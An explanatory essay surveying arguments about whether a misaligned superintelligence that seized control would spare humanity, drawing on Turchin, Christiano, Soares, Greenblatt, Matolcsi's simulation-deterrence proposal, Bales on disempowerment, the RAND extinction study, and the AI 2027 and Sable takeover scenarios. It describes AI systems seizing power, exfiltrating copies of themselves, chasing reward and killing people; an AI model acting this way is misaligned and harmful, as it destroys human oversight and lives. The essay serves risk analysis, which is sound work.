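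People are very unlikely to be worth the energy needed to keep them alive. The Earth absorbs about 15 million watts of sunlight for each person, enough to run 750,000 computers if they matched the brain's 20 watts. The AI could save energy by keeping people in shelters, but even the 100 watts that a body uses would run five such computers, which wouldn't need sleep. Today's computers probably fall well short of this efficiency, so people might remain more efficient for some kinds of thinking for a while. A superintelligence that was short of energy would have a strong reason to improve its computers.

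Yudkowsky also mentions Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. The example fits well because Europeans bought furs from Native Americans for centuries and took most of their land anyway.

AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* is more hopeful. It argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. If people could, they might put a plate of honey in the garden in exchange for the ants leaving the house, and both sides would gain. An AI could talk to people, and might offer to spare them if they kept out of its way.

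People wouldn't have to be good at any job to make this kind of deal. They would be offering their cooperation, which is valuable to the AI as long as removing them by force would be more trouble than keeping the bargain. That is most plausible soon after a takeover. Later, both might be so easy for the AI that it is hard to guess which would be easier.

### People as a source of knowledge

People might be harder to replace as a source of knowledge than as workers. A machine can take over a miner's job, but human history has happened only once. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, addresses this argument to the AI itself, in an open letter that gives a misaligned superintelligence selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity. Some of the reasons are about labour, such as having people sort rubbish or using their brains as computers, and machines could probably do that work better.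 Others are about information:

- Each person has unique information that would be almost impossible to reconstruct.
- Studying humanity could help an AI estimate how AIs arise elsewhere and what alien ones might be like.
- The people who built the AI know what goals they meant it to have.
- A mature AI might find a use for people that a younger one could not foresee.

The point about goals would persuade only an AI that wanted to do what its makers intended. A misaligned AI might understand what they wanted and not care.

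Turchin's best argument is that extermination is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can still kill them later. An AI that used a billionth of its resources to spare people would break even if there were a one-in-a-million chance that they would later help it achieve 0.1% more of what it wanted (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹). Turchin thinks sparing them could take an even smaller share. He estimates that a space station for all of humanity would need about 10 tonnes of material per person, or around 100 billion tonnes in total, which is one part in 60 billion of the Earth's mass.

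He also guesses that people would be worth about 1% of all the resources available to an AI. That seems far too high, but the argument would still work if the figure were a tiny fraction of that.

However, the AI could imagine people harming it, for instance by building a rival. Turchin replies that the two possibilities don't cancel out, because the AI could kill people later if they became dangerous. This is right only if the AI would notice the danger in time.

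According to a comment under *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge told an interviewer that life is so tangled that it is very hard to get rid of every dependency. An AI might therefore still need people in ways it hadn't noticed, which is a good reason to wait a few years before doing anything irreversible. Vinge also suggested that people could serve as a backup, since they would build intelligent machines again if the existing ones all disappeared. The backup argument is less convincing, because the new machines might have completely different goals. An AI that wanted its own goals to survive would do better to hide copies of itself.

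A letter to an AI may not be a good way to make these arguments. A commenter on Turchin's 2017 version objected that an AI should discount anything said by people who obviously want to stay alive. Turchin answered that this desire might also help them find strong arguments. He accepts that a superintelligence could think of all his points on its own, and writes mainly for a younger AI that might act before thinking of them. He estimates about a 1% chance that such messages would make an unsafe AI safer.

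Other people have since rewritten the letter. *Epistle to the Successors* is written in the hope that such arguments will end up in the training data of future AIs and influence their values. If that worked, it might be because an AI had come to care about people, whether or not they were useful to it.

### Would records or a few survivors be enough?

An AI could preserve what people know without keeping them all alive. Turchin himself asks any AI that has to kill people to freeze or scan their brains first, so that it could bring them back. He estimates that a few milligrams of very advanced computer memory could hold the information about humanity, and that a small group of living people would need a space base of several thousand tonnes at most. Such a base would have less than a ten-millionth of the mass of his station for everyone.

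In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI that wanted to preserve its history could record how people's atoms were arranged. They also doubt that it would be curious about people the way a human scientist might be. An AI could learn about the world without being fascinated by it, just as a chess program wins without feeling any determination. If it did want interesting minds to study, it could design more interesting ones than ours.

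*Will AI find us useful to keep around?* argues against the idea that an AI would benefit from human advice. A person working with a chess program now plays worse than the program does alone. An AI that wanted varied opinions could create many different AI minds, which could disagree with one another far more than people do and use less energy.

In the discussion of Soares's essay, Shulman objected that it had left out people's value for trade and science. Sparing people would take so few resources that even a slight scientific interest in them might be enough reason to do it. An AI that had scanned people couldn't be certain that the scans captured everything it would ever want to know, so a cautious one might keep some people as well.

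A superintelligence probably wouldn't need to keep many people for their knowledge. If it chose 10,000 people at random, the chance that none of them had a trait found in one person in a thousand would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The other eight billion would add mostly very rare traits and their own memories, which the AI could scan if it wanted them. An AI that kept only 10,000 people for study would still have let more than 99.999% of humanity die. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an essay that answers the arguments for preserving humanity one by one, accepts that some of them are good reasons to keep some people, but not nearly as many as there are now.

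## Could a very small reason be enough to spare people?

An AI that kept people only because they were useful would probably keep very few. Christiano and Greenblatt think that many more might survive a takeover, because an AI could keep everyone alive by giving up a billionth of its resources or less. Even an AI that didn't need people and cared about them only a little would have reason to spare them, as long as it cared about them more than about that small share of its resources.

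In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano compares this with how people spend money. Humanity's yearly income is roughly $100 trillion, so a trillionth of it is about $100. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He accepts that an AI might not care about people at all, but thinks humans are less likely to die from that than from conflict between AIs.

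Soares and Yudkowsky mostly argue about the AI's motive, not about how many resources it would give up by sparing people. They doubt that an AI would care about people even slightly, or that such slight concern would lead it to keep real people alive.

### Is a low price a reason?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses a comparison with Bernard Arnault mainly to show that being able to afford something is not a reason to buy it. Arnault could give $77 each to about 2.2 billion causes before running out of money, and there are far more possible causes than that, so he would pay for any particular one only if he wanted to.

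Readers pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77. He chose the recipients, though. Another reader imagined a future AI asking why it should spare humanity and not also give an Earth to each of the many AI models that came before it. A thousand such gifts, at a billionth of its resources each, would take only a millionth of the total, but the AI would still have to want to give them.

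A better objection is that people would only be asking to keep the sunlight they already have, not for a gift. Most people see a big difference between refusing to give someone $77 and stealing $77 from them, but that is because they care about not stealing. An AI that didn't care about that would treat the Earth's sunlight like any other sunlight and take it for a tiny gain. It would need a reason to spare people if it were completely indifferent to them. If it cared about them slightly, it would kill them only for a reason that outweighed its concern.

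Yudkowsky also argues that the size of the solar system hardly matters, because an AI that cared about people could keep them all alive with only the Earth. That is true, but their bodies alone would then use one part in 150,000 of the sunlight the planet absorbs. With a whole solar system or more, the AI could care far less about people and still decide to keep them. The Arnault comparison doesn't answer this part of Christiano's argument.

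### How much concern is enough?

A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes described an AI that loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion points by killing everyone, as many as it would gain by using 8 million stars. The reader thought this AI would slow down its industry to avoid killing people.

The AI would not slow down for long. By Ord's figures, about three galaxies move out of reach each year. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI loses 300 billion stars for every year it waits, so a very small reason to save everyone would justify a delay of only about 14 minutes. To accept a month's delay, the AI would have to value each person as much as three stars.

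Whether slight concern is enough therefore depends on its form. A society that sets aside a small share of its income for minor concerns spends more on them as it gets richer. An AI that behaved like this would eventually devote enormous resources to people. But an AI that put a fixed value on each life, and valued each additional star as much as the last, might let everyone die to avoid an hour's delay in reaching more stars. Christiano's $100 comparison fits the first kind of AI much better than the second.

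Keeping people alive could also become more expensive. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that an AI might be willing to pay a dollar to keep you alive, but if its industry were taking the Earth apart, air and food would no longer be freely available and someone would have to make them for you.

### Concern left over from training

Humans evolved without anyone trying to make them kind to weaker creatures. Yet Christiano, in another exchange with Soares, estimated that people would devote more than a millionth of their resources to giving such creatures what they want. AI developers do try to make their systems kind, by training them on the writing of people who are often kind and rewarding them for treating users well. Christiano also expects an AI's preferences to be a messy mix of many things, which makes it more likely that at least a trillionth of them will concern people.

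Humans are only one example, so this is limited evidence about AI. But Soares and Yudkowsky have no example of an advanced mind without any kindness, and Christiano thinks they are far too confident that an AI would have none.

Soares (2022) argued in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness depends on details of human history and biology. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances and have more children, but an AI could gain trust in other ways, such as by being consistently honest or letting others inspect its reasoning. People may also feel empathy because they understand others using the same parts of the brain they use to understand themselves. An AI built differently might recognise someone's pain without being troubled by it.

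Soares's most serious worry is what happens when an AI reflects on its own goals. Suppose it notices that it is kind to people it can see through a camera, but not to people far away. A person who noticed this might decide to be kinder to distant people, but the AI might resolve the inconsistency by no longer being kind to anyone.

Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less unusual. If ten separate things make humans kinder, other minds will probably have some causes of kindness of their own. He accepts one opposing argument, that evolution shaped human kindness before people became very intelligent, whereas developers keep training AIs as they get smarter. If kindness often made an AI do worse in training, further training would eventually remove it. Kindness might therefore survive training to help customers but not training to beat rivals by any means.

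Good behaviour from today's models doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would care about people even slightly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An AI might likewise treat people well because it wants high scores or approval. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time may not be 95% nice.

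But Christiano's argument requires only a tiny amount of real concern for people, which could exist alongside a much stronger wish for high scores. Nobody has a test that could detect a preference that small, let alone show whether it would survive as the AI became more intelligent.

### Would it settle for a substitute?

An AI might care about something that resembles humanity without wanting to keep the people who exist now. Soares called this moderately likely in his reply to Christiano. He compared it to people who set out to preserve nature but end up redesigning it to suit their tastes, for instance so that wild animals no longer suffer. An AI that set out to preserve humanity might likewise replace everyone with beings it liked better. The reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined these beings as simple simulated humans who tell the AI "amazing work" all day.

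This is partly why Soares thinks making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. Developers would have to give it a goal that refers to real people and their wishes, and make sure the goal keeps that meaning however intelligent the AI becomes. If they could do this for a trillionth of its preferences, they could probably do it for the rest.

That is a good argument against trying to engineer a small amount of concern as an easier alternative to alignment. It is a weaker reply to Christiano, who thinks the concern could arise by accident. He also doubts that the concern would have to be very precise. When people try to help an animal and it plainly hates what they are doing, they usually try something else. People could tell an AI that they didn't want to be killed or replaced, and an AI that cared about their wishes at all would have little trouble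 understanding that.

During this exchange, Soares became a little more open to the idea that a misaligned AI would alter people to suit itself instead of killing them. He also agreed that people would have a decent chance of a pleasant future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way. By then, he and Christiano disagreed less about how much an AI would care about people than about how likely it was to care in the right way.

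### Payment from other civilisations

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them, or scans of their brains, if it expected to meet aliens who did care and would buy them. Soares considers this plausible. One of his readers wondered why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want humans, and concluded that there might be many alien civilisations, so a few could care even if most didn't.

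Scans of people would be the obvious thing to keep, because they take up little space and need no food. In that case, everyone could die in the takeover and come back only if someone bought the scans and chose to run them.

The AI might also have to wait a very long time for any reward for sparing people. In his 2024 essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away. A reward from there would take at least 100 million years to arrive, so only an extremely patient AI would be interested.

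Aliens would also need an unusual kind of kindness, one that made them regret the loss of humans in particular. If they only wanted more happy beings, they could create some at home without trading with anyone. The reader of Greenblatt's notes still gave a 5 to 10% chance that trade with aliens, including trade without any contact, would make an AI care about people, compared with about 1% that its training would.

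A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that killing its makers might damage an AI's reputation. Other superintelligences could learn how it had treated those who did the most for it, and hesitate to trade with it. Another reader answered that humans would be in no position to punish betrayal, so killing them would reveal little about how the AI treated partners who could retaliate. The argument works better if the AI is unsure how others will judge it, because even a small chance of losing a very valuable deal could matter more than the resources it would save by killing people.

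### Could its world be a test?

An AI that had taken over the Earth might wonder whether the Earth was real or simulated, and Matolcsi proposes giving it a reason to do so. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 mailing-list post by Rolf Nelson, and Bostrom mentioned it in *Superintelligence*.

Suppose humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through a large part of the universe. Humanity could then run many realistic simulations of civilisations on the verge of building their first superintelligence. When a misaligned AI took control in one of them, the people running the simulation would watch what it did. Matolcsi wants them to reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets if it prevented anyone from building a dangerous rival, left people unharmed and rewrote its own code so that it would leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. If it harmed people, it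 would get at most a computer to run on.

Suppose an AI thinks it is in such a simulation with probability s. By sparing people, it gains ten planets if it is right and gives up one planet, the Earth, if it is wrong. Sparing them is the better choice if

10s > 1 − s

so s has to be above 1/11, or about 9%. Ten planets would not be enough for an AI that minded the delay, since a month could lose it a quarter of a galaxy. Matolcsi would pay such an AI much more.

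The AI has to rewrite its code before it is intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. If it checks first, it gets no reward. Later, as it spreads through space, it may become almost certain that its world is real, but by then it will have made itself unable to harm people.

Soares has argued that people today could not build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence. Matolcsi agrees, but he relies on descendants with galaxies full of computers and a superintelligence to help them. They would have to fool a young AI that had only just taken over.

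It is less clear that the AI would expect simulators to reward mercy. Soares sees no reason why they should. Matolcsi thinks humanity's own descendants would be the most obvious candidates for running such simulations, because few others would want to simulate the Earth at this exact moment. Expected rewards could also make people less safe. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the possibility that some AIs would help with a takeover because they expected future AIs to reward them for it.

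Other readers doubted that humanity would keep the promise. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on them, and he intends to contribute his own share if he gets the chance. He also admits that some AIs might never take the idea seriously, just as many shrewd politicians wouldn't.

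The most damaging objection is that misaligned AIs could run simulations too. An AI that had killed everyone could simulate young AIs that did the same and came to no harm. If AIs won far more often than people did, their simulations could greatly outnumber humanity's. The reader who pointed this out concluded that a sensible AI would ignore the number of simulations and consider only how likely humanity had been to win and how much humanity would have given in return.

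### Trading without any contact

Matolcsi considers his proposal a form of acausal trade, in which two parties cooperate even though neither can contact or affect the other. The clearest example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, which *Decisions are not about changing the world* discusses.

Suppose you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms, and each of you must either cooperate or betray the other. The payoffs are the same as in Salib and Goldstein's game between humanity and an AI, so you would get more by betraying your copy, whichever it chooses. But your copy thinks as you do, so it will make the same choice as you. You will get 3,000 each if you both cooperate and 1,000 each if you both betray, so you should cooperate even though your decision can't cause your copy to do anything.

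Christiano thinks similar reasoning might lead an AI to care very slightly about anything that matters to evolved civilisations. If many distant agents think the way it does, its decision to respect their values is evidence that they will respect its values too. Soares said this argument had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely. It rests on strong assumptions, since the AI has to see itself as similar to agents it will never meet and then guess that some of them would want it to spare humans.

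For people and an AI to make a deal, each would have to predict what the other would do, but they would not have to be alike. If humanity wins in some worlds and a misaligned AI that wants paperclips wins in others, people could make some paperclips for the AI where they win, in exchange for the AI leaving people alive where it wins. Both can be better off by their own standards, because people care a great deal about survival and the AI could get more paperclips in total.

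The AI will keep its side of the bargain only if the payment depends on its doing so. Soares compares an unconditional payment to playing the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Since the rock cooperates whatever you do, you may as well betray it. He thinks people who don't know how to build a safe AI would be unable to tell an unsafe one that would keep the bargain from one that would break it. That is a strong objection to a bargain struck before a takeover, but it is weaker against Matolcsi's version, because the people paying would have a superintelligence to predict the AI's behaviour.

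Whether the deal is worthwhile for the AI depends on a simple comparison. Let p be the share of worlds in which people win, F the fraction of their resources they would pay, and c the fraction the AI loses by sparing people. If it values resources equally in every world, it gains from the deal when

pF > (1 − p)c

The table shows how often people would have to win for this to be true.

| Fraction of resources people pay | If sparing people delays the AI by a month | If it delays the AI by a year |
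| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 1 world in 60,000 | 1 world in 5,000 |
| One in 10 million | 1 world in 6,000 | 1 world in 500 |
| One in a billion | 1 world in 61 | 1 world in 6 |

These conditions are not demanding if people have a reasonable chance of success. But Soares points out that a 20% chance of success is not the same as success in 20% of worlds. By "worlds" he means the branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, where the universe constantly splits as chance events turn out differently. You might give yourself a 20% chance of passing an exam because you don't know what is on the paper. But if the paper has already been printed, you may fail in nearly every branch that splits off from now on. Soares suspects that the outcome with AI is similarly close to settled.

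He supposes, for example, that people would need the equivalent of 75 coin tosses to all come up heads, so they would win in about one branch in 4 × 10²². If there are 20 billion reachable galaxies with 100 billion stars each, even a promise of every one of those stars would be worth only a twentieth of a star to the AI.

Matolcsi thinks the chance is much higher than that. He would also count worlds that split from ours 200 years ago, not just those that branch off from today, as long as their people were similar enough to offer the same deal. This reply seems fair, because a world with a different history might have prepared for AI much better.

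Soares also objects that the survivors would have to guess what each AI wanted, since for every AI that wanted paperclips there might be another that wanted giant gold obelisks. This doesn't matter much if the survivors can work out how common each goal is. If one AI in a hundred wants obelisks, only a hundredth of the payments go to obelisks, but the AIs that want them also rule only a hundredth of the lost worlds, so the two fractions cancel out.

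A remaining difficulty is that the AI has to care about what happens in other worlds. One that wanted paperclips only in its own universe would gain nothing from paperclips elsewhere. Such an AI might still respond to Matolcsi's simulations if it thought it could be inside one.

### Would the AI act on so small a motive?

An AI with a tiny motive to spare people might still kill many of them to take control. If mass killing raised its chance of success by one percentage point, that would be worth 1% of everything it hoped to gain, which is 10 million times as much as a motive worth a billionth of that total. Greenblatt and Matolcsi both accept that a slight motive would offer little protection during a takeover.

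An AI might also fail to act on the motive afterwards, as Greenblatt warned. That seems unlikely once it has spread through the solar system. A billionth of the Sun's output is about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the AI could put a huge amount of thought into people's welfare using only that fraction.

But it would have to decide whether to protect people long before it had such vast resources. A billionth of the computing power Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI is less than two thousandths of what one chip provides. An AI that devoted only a billionth of its computing power to people in its first weeks in control would hardly think about them. A far-sighted AI would see that it could devote more to people early and less later. An AI that was busy fighting rivals or building factories might not do this in time.

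## How would people live if they were spared, and would it still be a catastrophe?

An AI with only a slight reason to spare people would probably look for a way that takes few resources. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimates that preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, keeping people in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads would take the least.

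### Forms of survival

In the most generous case, people would keep the forests, oceans and climate, and go on living in their own towns. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggested that an AI might let people have a nice life on Earth but stop them from expanding further or interfering with its plans. Most people have never wanted to build a chip factory or settle another planet, so their daily lives might change little.

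If the AI's industry boiled the oceans, people could survive only in sealed shelters. If each person needs 100 watts of food energy and crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food, growing everyone's food would take 8 × 10¹³ watts of light. That is about four times the power civilisation uses now, but less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. People in the shelters would depend on the AI for light, air and water.

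People uploaded to a computer would need no air or food and could live in a simulated town, but they would depend on the AI to keep the computer running. Greenblatt counts them as alive only if they agreed to the procedure or would accept it on reflection. By this standard, if an AI scanned all of humanity without asking, some people would have survived and others would have died, even though the AI treated everyone the same way.

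If an AI kept only a few thousand people for study, it might never let their descendants leave their enclosure, and it could decide which of them had children.

An AI might also let everyone live out a normal life but prevent any more births. Humanity would then die out in little more than a century without the AI having killed anyone. Greenblatt's definition of extinction covers this case, because it includes any takeover that leads to all humans being dead within 300 years.

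### When does a takeover disempower people?

An AI can gain power without making anyone else weaker. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, compares this to a researcher who gets rich by curing cancer, while the patients become healthier and can do more too. So people would not necessarily lose anything if AIs became very powerful.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss:

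- Domination: an AI has illegitimate power over what people do.
- Incapacitation: people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops.

Power over people is not always domination. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players have agreed to this and benefit from it. People might also be able to live well under an AI that paid them to work for it, though Bales thinks it would probably still dominate them if it used its power only for its own ends.

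An AI is more likely to incapacitate and disenfranchise people if its goals are open-ended. A system that only has to advise on one share trade has little use for the world's farmland, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible might have a use for all of it.

Bales thinks an AI would have reason to control people directly only in a "Goldilocks zone" of power. A weaker AI couldn't control them, and a much stronger one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. An AI with modest goals might therefore dominate people for a while, then leave them alone once it grew stronger. One with unlimited goals might also stop giving people orders, but then take the land and energy they need to live.

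Even people who kept the Earth could be disenfranchised. Bales imagines them controlling most of its resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. They could govern themselves, but would have no say in what happened elsewhere. Even an AI that wasn't kind might accept this arrangement if people had weapons so destructive that the risk of retaliation outweighed anything it could gain by taking the Earth.

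Bales thinks the case for disempowerment is relatively strong if future AIs are as capable and ambitious as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect. But he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

### Why call it a catastrophe if nobody dies?

Most people who write about existential risk count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, even if humans live comfortably. People who could never leave the Earth or change who ruled them would lose most of what they might have achieved.

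A rough calculation shows how much that could be. Suppose people live for 100 years and the Earth can support ten billion of them for a billion years. About 2 × 10²¹ stars are within reach, going by Ord's figures and assuming 100 billion stars in each galaxy. Suppose people could settle one in a million of these stars, and each of those settled would support as many people as the Earth for as long.

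| What happens over the next billion years | Human lives still to come |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone dies in the takeover | None |
| An AI keeps 10,000 captives | 10¹¹ |
| Ten billion people live on the Earth | 10¹⁷ |
| People settle one reachable star in a million | 2 × 10³² |

The difference between people dying out and keeping the Earth is tiny compared with the last row. This helps explain why a prevailing approach to improving the future, as *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes it, treats both extinction and misaligned takeover as leading to futures of roughly zero value. But a billion years on Earth would still contain more than ten million times as many lives as there are people today. Confinement to the Earth will seem nearly as bad as extinction to someone who judges a future by how much of its potential people realise, but far better to someone who would be content with a long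 and happy future on one planet.

The calculation also leaves out the AI's own descendants. As Bales notes, Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI. If the AI filled the galaxy with happy and thoughtful minds, the long-term future might be very valuable without being human. Bales thinks that whether people count as disempowered in such a case may depend partly on whether the AI's civilisation is morally desirable. Anyone who values a misaligned takeover at roughly zero is assuming that the AI would create something about as worthless as a galaxy full of paperclips.

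Losing self-government would matter even to people who don't care about other stars. People under a human dictator can hope for a revolt, or at least for his death, but they could not correct the mistakes of an AI that had permanent control or stop it from changing its mind about sparing them. Rendall and colleagues treat this loss of control over the human future as a separate danger from war or defeat by a rival country. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that humanity could lose this control by 2100 and considers that conclusion immensely important morally.

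### Would a kind ruler be so bad?

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, asks whether being kept as pets would be so bad if the AI were friendly. The answer affects whether anyone should build a superintelligence, a choice Luck compares to boarding a plane. Most people accept a small risk of a crash, but nobody should board if the best they can hope for is to survive a hijacking.

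Luck is replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree. Sparrow relies on a theory of freedom that Luck illustrates with a horse. Even if the rider lets the horse go wherever it likes, the horse isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment. Citizens can avoid this position because they can overthrow a government that stops listening to them, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

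Luck replies that, by the same reasoning, people should hope God doesn't exist, since a perfectly good God would have even more power over them. He also imagines a future in which technology makes people so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. A superintelligence that could never act against their interests would have to let them do it, but one that dominated them could stop the attack. Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally free", meaning they have as much freedom as possible under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to. He compares this to parents' power over their children, though he accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the same way.

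Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* that this approach is highly problematic if people understand how the superintelligence works, and even more so if they don't. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, and he accepts that developing one might be very bad.

His argument is a good reason to doubt that rule by an AI would always be bad. It is much less reassuring about a misaligned AI that has taken control against people's wishes and spares them only because doing so uses a billionth of its resources. Such an AI would have no particular reason to give people as much freedom as possible.

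### Alive but not well

An AI that keeps people alive might not treat them well. If it only wanted living humans to exist, it could keep them as prisoners. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that pursuing a goal involving people might also serve their welfare while an AI was fairly weak, but not once it was superintelligent. For example, an AI that wanted people to say they were happy might at first have to treat them well. Later it could alter their brains so that they said it no matter what happened to them.

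Some outcomes could be worse than death. The same threats and leftover goals from training that might lead an AI to kill people could also lead it to make them suffer. Uploaded minds would be especially vulnerable, because an AI could copy them and keep them running indefinitely.

Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely. A threat is useful only against someone who cares about the victims and might give in, and it is unclear who that would be. He also expects that even if training did give an AI harmful preferences, the result would probably be much less bad than a world designed to maximize suffering. But people under an AI's complete control could not escape bad treatment, so survival would not always be better for them than death.

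### Is it misleading to say that everyone will die?

Yudkowsky has said on podcasts that a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Shulman objected that such statements are misleading if people would probably lose power but survive. He argued that most people care far more about whether someone will kill them and their families than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die could frighten them much more than the truth would. Shulman compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill everyone.

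Shulman was especially concerned because Soares cared more about the distant future than about whether people would literally die. The prediction that everyone would die was useful for persuading others to share Soares's priorities, so Shulman thought it needed particularly careful checking.

Soares replied that he had not thought about survival in depth, because he was mainly interested in making the future of the universe wonderful. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. Shulman answered that an AI could spare people even those restrictions without giving up much.

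Soares accepted that people might have a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid that an AI had turned into a computer. He saw no need to mention this in every warning, since people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about deadly dangers. He also suspected that most people would realise on reflection that they cared about more than pleasant lives for themselves and their families.

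Soares expected people to die, so he was not being dishonest. But Shulman was right that death and permanent loss of power are different predictions, and people need to know which one they are hearing. One reader of the discussion no longer knew what others meant by "P(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI disaster. It could refer to misaligned AI, everyone dying or bad outcomes in general.

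Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%, since either would be terrible. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to help prevent a takeover. But the difference matters enormously to a parent who mainly wants her children to live.

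## How likely is extinction if AI takes control?

Killing every human would be much harder than killing most of them. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, gives these figures in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He led the RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

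### What RAND found

The team examined nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, it could not target everyone or irradiate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

A pandemic was harder to rule out. The RAND team could not determine whether it was a likely extinction risk, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length. Some communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, so the AI would have to reach them or kill them in another way.

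Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, even if they had to move to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might refute their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it.

To cause extinction in any of these ways, an AI would need four things:

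- the aim of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any of the four requirements would fail to cause extinction, and that none of the three disasters could kill everyone by accident. This seems right for existing threats, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence that remakes the planet. Its industry could overheat the Earth or take all the farmland even if the AI wasn't trying to cause extinction.

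Survivors would also be less safe under an AI than after an ordinary disaster. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI in control could have billions of years to carry out its plans. The RAND team themselves noted that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

An AI that had taken over would control the physical systems and would have little left to hide. It might need people to run its machines, but only until it was self-sufficient. After that, whether anyone survived would depend mostly on what the AI wanted.

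### Two stories

Two well-known scenarios describe an AI takeover that ends in human extinction. In one, people die years after the AI takes control, and in the other they start dying before it does.

AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has two endings. In the one where the United States keeps racing China, an AI company's systems become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They gain power by giving excellent advice, and AI 2027 describes that December as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to share power, no war breaks out, and by late 2029 people have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income.

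Meanwhile, the AIs direct people to build factories that produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones that governments set aside for them, as well as large parts of the ocean. The AI expands around people for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle. It kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains for study or possible revival.

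In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), as summarized by SuperSummary, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from the company that made it, gets hold of 2,000 computer chips and spends several months earning money and recruiting people. It worries that someone will build a rival AI, but it can't yet kill everyone because it needs people to run the infrastructure. So it causes a pandemic and designs the treatments patients depend on, which lets it choose whom to save.

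Six months later, 10% of humanity has died. The shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and factories start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. Sable becomes a superintelligence three years after leaving the laboratory. It then invents far better machines, and the remaining people die, either because it kills them deliberately or because its industry boils the oceans.

| | AI 2027 (race ending) | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
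| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass killing begins | Mid-2030, over two years after people lose control | Within about a year of the AI's release |
| Machines the AI has by then | Robots and factories across large parts of the planet | A few thousand chips of its own and a few robots |
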